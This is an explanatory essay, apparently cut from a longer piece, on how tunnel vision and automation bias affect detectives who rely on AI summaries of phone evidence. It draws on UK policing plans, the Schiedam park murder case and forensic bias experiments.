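# Tunnel vision and automation bias when detectives rely on AI summaries of evidence

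## What are tunnel vision and automation bias, and where do AI summaries enter an investigation?

Tunnel vision means fixing on one suspect or one account of events and then seeking, reading and weighing evidence in light of it. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Police increasingly need to consider the two together because some detectives now start from an AI summary, in which a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) condenses a body of evidence and usually selects items as relevant. The worry is that a detective forms a theory from the summary and then has little reason to go back to the original messages, files and recordings from the device. Much of the evidence on whether detectives behave this way comes from other work, such as fingerprint comparison and X-ray reading.

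Suppose a detective is investigating a stabbing outside a bar. A witness has named a man called Daniel, and officers have seized his phone, which holds 60,000 messages. The detective, who has other cases open, receives the extraction along with a two-page AI summary and a list of 40 messages. One message near the top of the list, which Daniel sent that afternoon, reads "I'll sort him out tonight." The list leaves out a message far down in a group chat about five-a-side football that places Daniel in a different town at the time of the stabbing.

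The case is invented, but 60,000 messages is a modest number. IBTimes UK, in *UK Police Used AI to Dig Through 1.4TB of Evidence*, described an investigation in which detectives seized around two dozen smartphones holding about 1.4 terabytes of data. Using Nectar, a system from the American company Palantir, officers translated and processed more than 100,000 messages in one day. That is more than one message a second around the clock, so no officer can have read them all.

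### The biases and how they differ

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information so that it supports what one already believes. It can affect how a detective interprets a single line. A detective who already suspects Daniel reads "sort him out" as a threat, although Daniel may have meant that he would pay the man money he owed. Tunnel vision affects the investigation as a whole, once the detective chooses which leads to follow based on one theory. The detective requests location data only for Daniel's phone, and never visits the business partner who quarrelled with the victim a week earlier.

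Contextual bias occurs when information that is irrelevant to a task influences a judgement. For example, an audio examiner might learn that Daniel has confessed before deciding whether the voice in a voice note is his. The confession has no bearing on the acoustics, but it may sway the comparison. For the detective, the same confession is evidence. Whether information counts as biasing context therefore depends on the job, so the term is easier to apply to a laboratory than to a detective, who is supposed to consider nearly everything.

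Anchoring is the influence of an early piece of information on later judgements. One detective reads the apparent threat first and puts the chance of Daniel's guilt at 80 per cent, then reads the football message and lowers it to 50. A colleague who reads the same two messages in the opposite order ends at 20. The difference comes from the order alone, since neither detective had a suspect in mind beforehand.

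Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when the detective reads the 40 listed messages and never finds the one about football. A commission error is accepting something wrong because it appears in the machine's output. If the summary includes Daniel arranging to meet the victim at nine, when the victim proposed it and Daniel never replied, a detective who copies the arrangement into the interview plan has made a commission error. Both terms refer to the person's mistake. A model's mistake in leaving out a message leads to an omission error only if the detective relies on the list.

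British police have already made a commission error that became public. In 2025 West Midlands Police used inaccurate intelligence in the run-up to a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters attending a football match, including a reference to a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later letter to Parliament in which the chief constable traced the error to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The force had believed the information came from a Google search.

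Tunnel vision and automation bias can each occur without the other, but they can also reinforce each other. If the machine selects mostly incriminating messages, those that point towards Daniel's guilt, the selection can give the detective the theory that he is guilty. The detective then has less reason to look for exculpatory messages, which point away from his guilt. The detective's theory can also influence what the machine selects, depending on where in the process the machine is used.

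### From the seized phone to the charge

England and Wales serve as the example here because the government there has published its plans in some detail. Officers first decide which devices to seize and which to send for examination. Those sent join a queue, and the Home Office said in *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) that around 20,000 devices may be awaiting analysis at any time. A technician then copies the contents. Every step after that reduces the amount of material a person has to look at.

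The investigator then searches the material, making the first decision about what to read. This may mean entering names, dates or slang for drugs, or keeping only the chats with one contact. The choice of terms reflects whatever idea of the case the investigator already has. A colleague can run the same keywords again and get the same result. With a language model, the investigator may write a request in ordinary sentences, and the request can include a theory of the case, as in "messages in which Daniel threatens the victim". Calder and colleagues warn that nuances in wording can skew the answer and that the same input can produce a different output on another day.

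The software then makes a preselection, choosing which items a person sees first, or sees at all. A detective who scrolls far enough can still find the football message in a ranked list, but not if a filter has removed it. The usual measure of how much a selection catches is recall, the share of relevant items that a search or summary finds. At 95 per cent recall, a search of a phone with 200 relevant messages still misses ten, and the detective cannot tell from the recall figure whether the alibi is among them.

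The model rewords the messages it summarizes as well as selecting from them. If the messages are in a foreign language, a tool may have translated them first. Calder and colleagues call this use of one tool's output as the next tool's input "tool chaining", and warn that the combined effect of the errors may be difficult to quantify. A detective who does not read the language cannot check the summary against the original messages without an interpreter.

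The detective now has to decide how much of the original material to open, and automation bias would do most of its damage at this point. The detective could open nothing, only the flagged messages, the flagged messages with the conversation around them, or a sample of the messages the tool did not flag. The law requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from a suspect, but it does not specify how many messages to read.

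Later, a disclosure officer and a prosecutor also decide what to read. The disclosure officer examines the retained material, lists on a schedule whatever is relevant but not part of the prosecution case, and tells the prosecutor about items that might help the defence. The prosecutor decides which items to inspect from the descriptions on that schedule. Police can charge less serious offences themselves. For more serious ones, the Crown Prosecution Service, the national prosecuting authority, decides whether there is enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and whether the public interest requires a prosecution.

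A trial may never test any of this. According to official figures cited by Calder and colleagues, 73 per cent of magistrates' court cases and 61 per cent of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea. The prosecution can then base what it tells the sentencing court on the police summary of the case.

Police could use language models at many points in an investigation besides the phone summary. Calder and colleagues identified 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could plausibly give these models within five years, some of which are already being trialled.

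| Stage | Tasks for a language model |
|---|---|
| Community policing and offender management | Answering officers' questions about policy |
| Intelligence | Summarising documents; summarising charts and other graphics; summarising video; searching video for a described person or object; redacting |
| Investigation | Transcribing interviews; translating transcripts; suggesting questions for a witness or victim; drafting witness statements; generating keywords; finding passages in different statements that corroborate each other; listing the points to prove that a statement has not covered; answering risk-assessment questions |
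| Charging decision | Drafting the police report that summarises the case |

Two of the investigation tasks on the list are relevant to tunnel vision. A tool that collects corroborating passages is designed to find agreement, and the list includes no tool for collecting contradictions. A tool that lists the points still to prove directs the officer toward evidence that would complete the case against the suspect. The list is not exhaustive, however, and developers could build tools that do the opposite.

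Calder and colleagues describe 17 risks, with 42 examples of how these could advance a case that should stop or stop one that should continue. The first risks listed are omissions and additions in the output. The others range from cultural misreadings of slang to the difficulty of finding an expert witness who can explain a tool in court. The list does not include the officer's own tendency to rely on the output, although the paper calls human review crucial. The paper is an analysis of what could go wrong, and the researchers did not observe officers at work.

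### What police use in late 2026

Makers of phone-analysis software describe its functions in general terms. In Magnet Forensics' sponsored article *AI in digital forensics*, Brandon Epstein, a former detective who works for the company, claims that AI can review large datasets consistently, group or rank information by defined criteria, and find patterns that would otherwise take a long time to spot. He says these functions are now common in commercial products, full review remains available "when required", and the investigator still decides what is relevant. The article gives no figures on how often investigators use full review. It reports that 68 per cent of digital forensics and incident response professionals use AI in their work, but that figure comes from a report on enterprise teams and is a poor guide to police use.

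The public record of the police's own use of AI is patchy. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the campaign group Liberty, cites a map by the Probable Futures research project that found over 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales, though the count includes far more than summary tools. Nectar began as a pilot in Bedfordshire Police with Home Office funding, according to *Police pilot advanced data platform to tackle serious and organised crime* (2025), a notice from EMSOU, the East Midlands regional unit that contracted Palantir. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reported that more tools for analysing phone data with AI were being developed with Palantir.

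The clearest example outside Britain comes from South Korea. Science & Technology in Policing's *Innovations in natural language processing* describes how researchers from the national police agency ran three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, on more than 140,000 anonymised messages from phones that police had seized in drug investigations. Newer models have since replaced all three. The messages are about as close to a detective's material as a study can get, but the researchers tested the software rather than how detectives use it.

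The largest planned use is in England and Wales. PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, opened on 10 June 2026 with £75 million over three years. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) lists its first priorities, including pilots in up to ten forces to help officers "triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence". The pilots were to run over 2026–27, with all forces to follow in 2027. According to the government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), chief officers still decide whether to use a given tool. PoliceAI is to publish a register of the tools in use. At the launch, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, conceded that "AI models will always hallucinate" (*Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*), meaning that they will sometimes produce false statements. Jones also promised technical assessments of how well the AI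 performs, but finding out what detectives read once they have its output would take a different kind of study.

The disclosure rules are also set to change. In July 2026 the government accepted 35 of the 45 recommendations in a review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). In the main change for detectives, the Home Office undertook to amend the code of practice on how investigators handle material. Officers would be allowed to use technology to identify relevant material and would not be expected to review every item by hand in all cases. The Home Office also supported the aim of a separate proposal, from the judge Brian Leveson, that AI tools should write the descriptions on disclosure schedules once pilots have succeeded. If that happens, a detective and the prosecutor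 who checks the case could each be relying on a different AI summary.

The argument for the reforms is that they would reduce workload. An average fraud case contains over 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, and in 2022/23 officers spent an estimated 532,000 hours on disclosure work and case files that prosecutors later assessed as needing no further action. The government that committed to the reforms has since left office. On 25 November 2026 the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into technology in policing, including the plans for how forces adopt it (*New inquiry*, 2026).

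Two days before PoliceAI opened, news broke of a pause in police use of AI. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that several forces had begun using commercial AI tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before the tools had been fully assessed. Alex Murray, the centre's interim director, had intervened in some cases to stop this, and demanded accuracy "beyond reasonable doubt". In August, the computing lecturer Simon Thorne connected the pause with the case of a suspended Derbyshire detective in Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). The detective allegedly instructed a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review, and nobody had brought charges when Thorne wrote. TechSpot's *UK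 detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that by October the police watchdog was investigating a senior Derbyshire officer over the alleged use of Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases.

Murray considered the processing of large volumes of digital evidence one of the areas where police can manage the risks of AI more effectively. On Copilot, Murray described every force's policy as "Check everything that it produces". Thorne objects that this checking uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save. Officers can also miss omissions when they check a summary of phone evidence. An officer who compares each sentence with the messages behind it will catch the false ones, which deals with commission errors, but can still miss the football message that clears Daniel because it is not in the summary.

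## Why do detectives fix on one suspect?

Detectives can fix on the wrong person without being dishonest, and often for a sensible reason. They have to start somewhere, and someone was near the scene, has a criminal record or quarrelled with the victim. In the classic account, *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, Findley and Scott (2006) blame ordinary habits of reasoning and the pressures of the job, but also the justice system itself, which in some respects demands tunnel vision or teaches it as policy. Quoted on a University of Wisconsin–Madison news page, Findley says tunnel vision misleads prosecutors, judges and even defence lawyers, as well as investigators.

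*The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* (Gudjonsson, 2021) describes ways police can arrive at the wrong suspect. Officers may believe they can tell from someone's manner that he is lying, give too much weight to a first impression, or be slower to give the benefit of the doubt to a person with a record. In a Norwegian murder case, a psychiatrist's profile singled out the victim's cousin, who had a history of sexual misbehaviour at school, and a court wrongly convicted him.

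Once a detective has a suspect, the theory of the case affects which evidence the detective requests, and so what the file contains. If the detective in the invented stabbing case requests records only on Daniel, some will look suspicious, as they would for almost anyone, and there will be no comparable file on the business partner. The case against Daniel can therefore grow even if the detective weighs every item fairly.

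Fixing on one suspect usually also affects how detectives weigh evidence. If the suspect is Daniel, the detective files a statement from a witness who saw him near the bar without further questions, but asks a witness who saw him somewhere else about the lighting, the time and how much the witness had drunk. These are good questions, and the detective should ask both witnesses.

Pressure makes it harder for detectives to give up their first suspect. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) point out in *What happened and what proves you wrong?* that media attention pushes investigators to solve serious crimes quickly, and that under time pressure a first theory of guilt may lead them to filter out whatever contradicts it. A detective with a full caseload who reconsiders the suspect has to find time to do so, and has to tell colleagues that they may have spent weeks on the wrong man.

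### The Schiedam park murder

On 22 June 2000, an eleven-year-old boy named Maikel came out of the bushes in the Beatrixpark in Schiedam, near Rotterdam, and called for help. A man had attacked him and killed his ten-year-old friend Nienke. Maikel had survived by pretending to be dead. A passing cyclist, Kees B, rang the emergency number at 18:08, and two Dutch courts later convicted him of the murder. Most of what is known about how he came to be convicted is from Posthumus (2005), a prosecutor's review of the case for the heads of the Dutch prosecution service.

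Maikel described a young white man with a very pale face and a lot of spots. Police circulated the description, and tips and searches of police records produced 547 names. Nobody responded to the description by naming Kees B, but three tips in the first week named Wik H, who had committed the crime. The team gave Wik H medium priority and opened a thin file, and Posthumus found no sign that anyone investigated him further.

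Kees B remained a witness until 12 July, when a boy in nearby Vlaardingen, the son of a police officer, recognised him as the man who had propositioned him a year earlier. Kees B admitted this at once, and told detectives a few days later that he approached children for sex. He had also been at the scene at 18:08, and his bicycle looked like one that witnesses had seen lying in the grass near the bushes, so detectives had good reason to investigate him further.

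But the suspect did not look like the man Maikel had described. Maikel had also seen him on the bridge minutes after the attack and had not identified him as the attacker. The prosecutor who handled the appeal wrote in her notes that he did not fit the description at all.

The timing was also a problem. Maikel said the attacker had seized them just after 17:15. Colleagues of Kees B said they normally worked until 17:30 and thought they had done so that day. The firm had no time clock, so police seized the tachograph discs, which record a lorry's movements, from two courier lorries that had called that afternoon. Lenz and colleagues treat the tachograph data as confirming that he could not have reached the park in time, but the two discs disagreed and police did little to check either device. The appeal prosecutor thought it quite implausible that he had left before 17:22, when the last lorry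 drove off. The fastest estimate for the ride was about eleven minutes, so leaving at 17:22 would have put him in the park at about 17:33, more than a quarter of an hour too late on Maikel's account.

Posthumus found that police pursued other leads through the summer, although accounts of the case, including that of Lenz and colleagues, often say they soon focused on Kees B. The team spent time on a man posing as a priest, watched a tram route on which Maikel thought he had seen the attacker, and for weeks suspected Maikel himself. According to the prosecutors and team leaders, officers arrested Kees B on 5 September to question him and see whether they could rule him out.

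They questioned him for about eight hours on each of the next two days. Over the weekend he confessed, withdrew the confession on Sunday morning, and confessed again that afternoon. From the following week on, he denied everything. He had been questioned for at least 16 hours before he confessed, and Gudjonsson cites an average of 16.3 hours in proven false confessions. Officers did not film the weekend interviews. Posthumus concluded that they had not used pressure that would be improper whoever the suspect was, but that this suspect may have needed more care.

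Posthumus dates the tunnel vision from this point. The team leader reduced the size of the team. Officers put aside even the high-priority files and left the remaining tips unexamined. They had built a database that could have listed men who matched the description, had a record of sexual offences and lived nearby. As far as Posthumus could tell, nobody ever searched it. In January 2001 the Netherlands Forensic Institute suggested taking DNA from more people around Nienke. The team declined because its suspect had confessed. The team leader and the lead prosecutor also feared that investigating anyone else would look like doubt and weaken the case.

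In the case against Kees B, evidence that did not fit was explained away. Forensic scientists found none of his DNA at the scene or on the victim, Nienke, but they did find an unknown person's DNA under her fingernails and on her left boot. Cleiren notes in *Vijftien jaar na de evaluatie van de Schiedammer parkmoord* that both courts heard about these traces. The appeal prosecutor argued that DNA passes between people very easily, even in a handshake. Posthumus objected that the attacker's hands should then have left DNA too, so the absence of Kees B's DNA counted in his favour.

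The team's view of his character changed in a similar way. Before the arrest, officers had thought him unstable and easily led, and one prosecutor recalled the police saying he might confess if they handled him too roughly. When he later held firm through long filmed interviews, detectives and the lead prosecutor took this as a sign that he was not suggestible after all, and that the confession was therefore genuine. It is hard to think of anything he could have said in those interviews that would have helped him.

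Some members of the team had doubts about Kees B's guilt. Two analysts and a colleague tried to construct a timeline in which he could have committed the murder, and the colleague told Posthumus that they had failed. The deputy leader, who was on holiday when Kees B confessed, tried to widen the inquiry in October but never said outright that he had doubts. Many officers said afterwards that there had been room for dissent, though hardly anyone had used it. They also said that everyone felt pressure from the press, the mayor and senior officers but that it had not influenced their decisions, though it would have been hard for them to know whether it had.

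The police then summarised the evidence for the court. Posthumus compared the summary's account of the bicycle with the witnesses' full statements and found that the differences were always to Kees B's disadvantage. One witness had said that the bicycle in the photographs closely resembled the one he had seen, but that he thought it was a different one because the lock was wrong. The summary mentioned only the resemblance. Senior officers also removed passages from the interview transcripts as "not relevant", sometimes dozens of pages at a time, and in many of these Kees B said he was innocent. Many other denials stayed in, and the full witness statements were in the file. Posthumus saw no bad faith in the summary. The people who compiled it were sure of his guilt and did not see why the omitted material mattered.

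Two analysts had also compiled an "evidence guide" by hand for the prosecutors, who did not use it. In a 2005 footnote, Posthumus warned that readers of such a guide may stop looking at the underlying documents and stop thinking about the file for themselves.

On 29 May 2001 the Rotterdam court sentenced Kees B to 18 years in prison and compulsory psychiatric treatment for the attack in the park and two other offences involving children. According to ProDemos' *Rechtenteller Informatiekaarten* (2016), the judges found no single piece of evidence convincing but considered the combination irrefutable. Weak items of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but here the confession had influenced how the police read several of the other items. For example, his phone had used the same mast on the day after the murder as it had for the emergency call, and the police took this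 to mean that he had gone back to the park. There is no sign that anyone checked how large an area the mast covered.

The appeal court upheld Kees B's conviction in 2002. *Mag het ook een onsje meer zijn?*, by Knol and de Meijer, describes a first request to reopen the case, which argued that the confessions were false. The Supreme Court refused it in September 2004, a month after Wik H had told the authorities about his own part in the crime. Kees B left prison that December, after more than four years in custody. In April 2005 the Rotterdam court sentenced Wik H to 20 years and compulsory psychiatric treatment. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, one speaker said that Maikel had described Wik H well. Dutch police later began appointing critics for complex investigations.

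### What experiments add

Experiments can show better than the Schiedam case how much a named suspect by itself changes the way people read evidence, because nobody can rerun that investigation without the confession. In 2009 the American legal scholar Barbara O'Brien gave volunteers a mock police file and asked some of them to name a suspect partway through. Those who named one interpreted ambiguous evidence as more consistent with that suspect's guilt, and proposed more lines of inquiry aimed at the suspect, than people who read the same file without naming anyone.

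O'Brien then tested ways to reduce this bias. According to Lenz and colleagues, telling participants to try to prove their own theory wrong reduced it, but having them come up with alternative theories did not. Lenz and colleagues put the effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person in the less biased group would show less bias than about 73 per cent of the other group. Someone can list other suspects and still believe in the first, but it is harder to look for reasons why the first might be innocent without rereading the evidence. O'Brien tested volunteers rather than detectives, and they had learned of their suspect only minutes earlier.

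In a 2008 experiment with Anna Rebelius, the Swedish psychologists Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag gave police trainees a homicide case with a suspect, then one more piece of evidence that either supported or contradicted the suspect's guilt. The trainees rated the evidence as less reliable when it contradicted guilt. The difference was larger for witness evidence than for DNA, which leaves less room for interpretation. The experiment did not test text messages, but they are probably closer to witness evidence in this respect, since a date or a nickname can be as uncertain as Daniel's apparent threat.

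Other studies have found the bias less consistently than these two. Lenz and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on reducing it and found that several could not test their remedy properly because the participants had not shown the bias. Possible reasons include small samples, the use of students, weak manipulations and participants who were not very engaged. Lenz and colleagues had a similar problem with the materials they wrote for an experiment with German police. They based the case on Schiedam, including the confession, and first tried it on 36 people recruited online. On a scale from 0 to 100, these readers rated the guilt of the character based on Kees B at 51 on average and that of an unknown other person at 41, a difference too uncertain to show that they suspected him more. In the real case, the confession persuaded the prosecutor and the team leader, and they stopped looking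 for anyone else.

Written cases like these, called vignettes, can show how people weigh evidence that someone has already selected for them. They are much less informative about how people search for evidence, and in Schiedam a failure in the search caused most of the harm, when the team abandoned the list of names. Vignettes also simplify the evidence. The version for the German officers gives the suspect a clock-out time, whereas the real investigators had two conflicting tachograph discs and colleagues who thought they remembered. A participant who reads alone and briefly has no stake in the answer and has never met the suspect, which may make the bias weaker than in a long investigation. Working alone could also make the bias stronger, since a real detective has colleagues and a prosecutor who may object.

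### When it is right to concentrate on one person

There is a good argument for fixing on one suspect. No team can investigate everyone equally, and stopping the search once a strong suspect appears is often efficient and correct. In the Schiedam case, searching more widely took a lot of work. Four members of the team entered data on the 547 people and the analysts spent much of their time on the files, but the work was still unfinished when Kees B. was arrested. Posthumus accepts that a large inquiry has to make choices, because there is always more to investigate than anyone can manage, and that in many cases the suspect's guilt is not in doubt. The strength of the argument depends on how often the first strong suspect is the right one, and we can't get that figure from vignettes or reviews of famous mistakes.

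A detective can also concentrate on one suspect without misjudging the evidence. Suppose a detective puts the chance that Daniel is guilty at 80 per cent, or odds of four to one. The football message then turns up, and the detective judges it four times as likely to exist if Daniel is innocent as if he is guilty. The odds drop to even, or 50 per cent. A colleague who started at 95 per cent, or nineteen to one, should end at about 83 per cent after reading the message. Both have reasoned correctly, and the colleague has good grounds to keep Daniel as the main suspect. Concentrating on Daniel becomes bias if the colleague is so sure of his guilt that the message hardly seems to count as evidence.

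In practice the line is less clear, because strong evidence on one side is a fair reason to doubt a source on the other. If camera footage shows Daniel outside the bar, a friend who places him in another town is probably mistaken or lying. The lower ratings that Ask and Granhag's trainees gave to contradictory evidence can therefore be reasonable in some cases. Whether they are depends on how strong the case against the suspect already was, and on whether the person who doubts the evidence goes on to check it.

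Reasonable focus, then, leaves the detective able to discover that the theory is wrong. The detective decides beforehand what evidence would clear Daniel, then looks for it. The detective checks whether the football message was a joke or came from someone who had borrowed Daniel's phone, and asks the same about the message that sounds like a threat. Other leads can wait, as long as somebody returns to them when evidence turns up against the main theory. By this standard, the team's interest in Kees B in July was reasonable, and so was its plan to question him to rule him in or out. After the confession, the team had a timeline that did not fit and a stranger's DNA, but it did not go back to the list of names. Posthumus thought that looking into other possibilities would have been a sign of strength. If they had led nowhere, the case against Kees B would have been stronger.

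### What reviews of wrongful convictions can show

Posthumus and his team read the police log, the tip forms and officers' private notes, and interviewed almost everyone involved. He could therefore establish when the search narrowed and what people knew at the time, which no experiment can do. His evidence had gaps, because the leader of the police team had thrown away his notes, the police had lost the scans of about 3,500 pages, and the two detectives who took the confession answered questions only in writing. Posthumus was also a prosecutor examining prosecutors, although two outside experts helped him. His instructions excluded the judges' role.

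Posthumus also knew the outcome, as every reviewer of a wrongful conviction does. The neglected tip about Wik H stands out now that he is known to be the killer, but in the summer of 2000 it was one of hundreds. Reviews of this kind start from cases that went wrong, so they contain no comparison with cases in which detectives dropped every other lead after a confession and had the right person. They can show that tunnel vision occurred and how it worked, but not how often it leads to a wrongful conviction or how much it contributed compared with everything else that went wrong. Posthumus considered the false confession the main basis for the conviction, and did not claim that the court would have decided differently if it had seen the witness statements missing from the file.

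Whether the theory or the confession comes first also varies from case to case. In an Icelandic investigation that Gudjonsson describes, into the disappearance of two men in 1974, the theory came first. Detectives pursued an unfounded rumour that men linked to a Reykjavik club were behind one of the disappearances. In 1976 they released these men without charge and turned to others, whom they held in solitary confinement and questioned, in one case for 340 hours. The Supreme Court convicted six people in 1980, although there were no bodies or forensic evidence and the confessions contradicted one another. A rule that made police keep other leads open after a confession might have helped Kees B., but it would have come too late in Iceland, where detectives already had a theory before anyone confessed.

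A finding of tunnel vision does not settle whether the suspect was innocent, either. *Review finds detectives left out crucial evidence in Deventer murder case* (DutchNews.nl, 2022) reports on Ernst Louwes, a financial adviser whom a Dutch appeal court convicted in 2004 of killing a client. Louwes has always denied it. Three forensic specialists reviewed the investigation and found that detectives had ignored evidence that could have undermined the case against him. Detectives can also ignore such evidence when the suspect is guilty, and in most of those cases nobody will ever order a review.

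## How does outside information sway forensic examiners?

Contextual bias is easier to study in fingerprint examiners than in detectives. An examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print and judges whether the same finger made both. Researchers can give examiners the same prints with different stories about the case and see whether the stories change their judgement.

### Fingerprints

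Fingerprints from crime scenes are often partial or smudged, and even two clean prints of the same finger differ slightly because skin stretches and pressure varies, so the examiner has to decide which differences matter. If a ridge stops in the suspect's print but continues in the crime-scene print, an examiner who expects a match may attribute the difference to dirt or pressure, while one who expects no match may treat it as real and rule the suspect out. Expectation may also change how much similarity the examiner requires before declaring a match. Both effects are weaker when the prints are clear.

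In 2005, the cognitive psychologist Itiel Dror, the fingerprint expert David Charlton and colleagues tested whether emotional information about a crime affects how people compare fingerprints. They asked 27 students to judge 96 pairs of prints, half of them clear and half too poor to settle. Students declared a match in 47 per cent of the poor pairs when they had heard no story, 58 per cent after stories and photographs of violent crimes, and 66 per cent when the researchers also flashed the words "guilty" and "same" on the screen for less than a tenth of a second. With clear pairs, the stories, photographs and flashed words made no significant difference. Every student saw the most emotional material last, however, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the rise.

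Outside information swayed professionals too. In a later experiment, colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of fingerprints during normal work and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an error that led to the arrest of an innocent American, Brandon Mayfield. In fact, each pair was one that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still saw a match. But a famous mistake is an extreme prompt, and the experiment did not test how often examiners change their decisions when they re-examine old cases without it.

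Dror and Charlton added that comparison in 2006 and used more ordinary information. They gave each of six examiners eight pairs of prints from the examiner's own past casework, four that the examiner had called matches and four that the examiner had excluded. Half the pairs came with no information about the case. The rest came with a detail that contradicted the earlier decision, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed their earlier decisions on four of the 24 pairs that came with such a detail, or 17 per cent.

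The examiners also changed their decisions on two of the 24 comparisons that came without a detail, or 8 per cent. If the six changes had fallen at random across the 48 comparisons, at least four would have involved a detail about one time in three, so the experiment alone cannot separate the effect of the details from examiners' ordinary inconsistency. One examiner made three of the six changes, and two examiners made none.

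All four changes that followed a contradictory detail were to earlier matches, after information that pointed towards innocence. No examiner changed an exclusion to a match after hearing of a confession or something similar, and the only exclusion that became a match did so without any outside information. Matches may be easier to overturn than exclusions because examiners need a lot of agreement to declare a match but only one clear difference to exclude. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that confessions sway examiners than the 17 per cent figure suggests. Five of the six changes were to difficult pairs, which gives some support to the idea that outside information has more effect on judgements of ambiguous items.

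Examiners can also react to outside information by becoming more careful. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Sixteen saw conclusions attributed to an internationally known expert, 12 saw conclusions supposedly from an ordinary trained examiner, and 15 saw none. Those who saw someone else's conclusions became more reluctant to declare a match. These 28 specialists made four errors in 168 comparisons, while medical students who took the same test made 46 errors. Because the error counts compare specialists with students, they are better evidence for the value of training than for the effect of seeing the conclusions. Caution can also do harm, since a match that an examiner holds back might have identified the real offender and cleared someone else.

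In a more recent experiment, *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) varied how much case information expert fingerprint examiners and students saw before they compared fingerprints and shoe marks. Hiding the information made no difference to their judgements. The experts did better than the students on fingerprints but no better on shoe marks, even though the two tasks look alike. Since expertise did not carry over between such similar tasks, bias in judging fingerprints may not carry over to judging text messages. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, still called for more research on how cognitive factors affect fingerprint examiners.

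### One hard drive and 53 examiners

Digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of data from computers and phones, is much closer to what detectives do with AI summaries. In *Cognitive and human factors in digital forensics* (2019), the Norwegian researcher Nina Sunde and Dror had already described seven sources of human error in the field and argued that some are specific to it. In the Forensic Focus interview *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*, she recalled that people in law enforcement talked about objective digital evidence and facts that spoke for themselves, and that she had never heard any of them warn about bias.

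In 2021 Sunde and Dror published the first experiment on the question. They gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same evidence file, based on a scenario in which someone had leaked confidential information. The file contained what a work computer would hold, including documents, emails, chats and browsing history, and each examiner worked alone. The examiners came from Canada, Denmark, Finland, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, according to Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*.

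The groups differed in the information they received about the suspect. One group heard only the scenario. Another heard that the suspect had confessed, and a third heard that she had sided with the workers in a conflict over wages, which gave her a possible motive. According to Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts*, the researchers told the fourth group that the police thought someone had framed her.

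The researchers then counted how many of 11 chosen traces, or pieces of digital evidence, each examiner reported. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that examiners who thought the suspect might be innocent found the fewest traces, and those who had heard about the wage conflict found the most. Examiners who had heard of a confession found about as many as those who knew only the scenario.

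Oddly, a possible motive had more effect than a confession. The confession may have made the case look finished, while the motive gave examiners something to look for. In Schiedam, the police stopped looking at other suspects once Kees B had confessed. But the experiment did not test why the groups differed, so this explanation is a guess.

Examiners with the same information also disagreed a great deal. Sunde and Dror measured their agreement with a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually regard 0.8 or more as strong and anything below 0.667 as inadequate. Agreement on which traces they noticed was highest among examiners who had heard of the confession, at 0.51, followed by the group that thought the suspect might have been framed, at 0.44. Bastian reports that agreement was also low on what the traces meant and what to conclude from them.

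Most examiners missed many of the 11 traces, although none was complex. Two thirds found between five and eight, about a quarter found between one and four, and nobody found them all. A tired examiner working alone might miss four important messages on a phone, so an AI summary that leaves out three could still be more complete than the examiner's work, even though it falls short of a complete reading.

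Sunde told Forensic Focus that the experiment's sample was small, with 65 people agreeing to take part and 53 finishing. If the researchers divided the examiners evenly, each group had only about 13 people, and individuals varied so much that a few unusually thorough ones could shift a group's result. Counting traces also cannot distinguish a biased search from a short one. An examiner who thought someone had framed the suspect might have passed over incriminating files, or might have stopped earlier because there seemed to be less to find.

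Even so, this study is better evidence about how detectives examine phones than the fingerprint studies are. The participants were practitioners, and unlike volunteers who read a written case, they had to find the evidence themselves in a file that included chats and emails. But they were looking for signs of a leak on a computer, with no suspect to interview and no colleagues to talk to. A detective reading 60,000 messages about a stabbing has both, and usually knows far more about the suspect.

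Digital examiners can learn case information from the examination request or from conversations with investigators. A presentation at the digital forensics conference DFRWS (2025) reported that the field has few formal rules aimed at reducing bias, and that most of those are indirect. Examiners may not see the need for such rules. Sunde said that when she asks her students whether bias might affect their own decisions, a high proportion still say it is not a problem.

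### When the outside information is right

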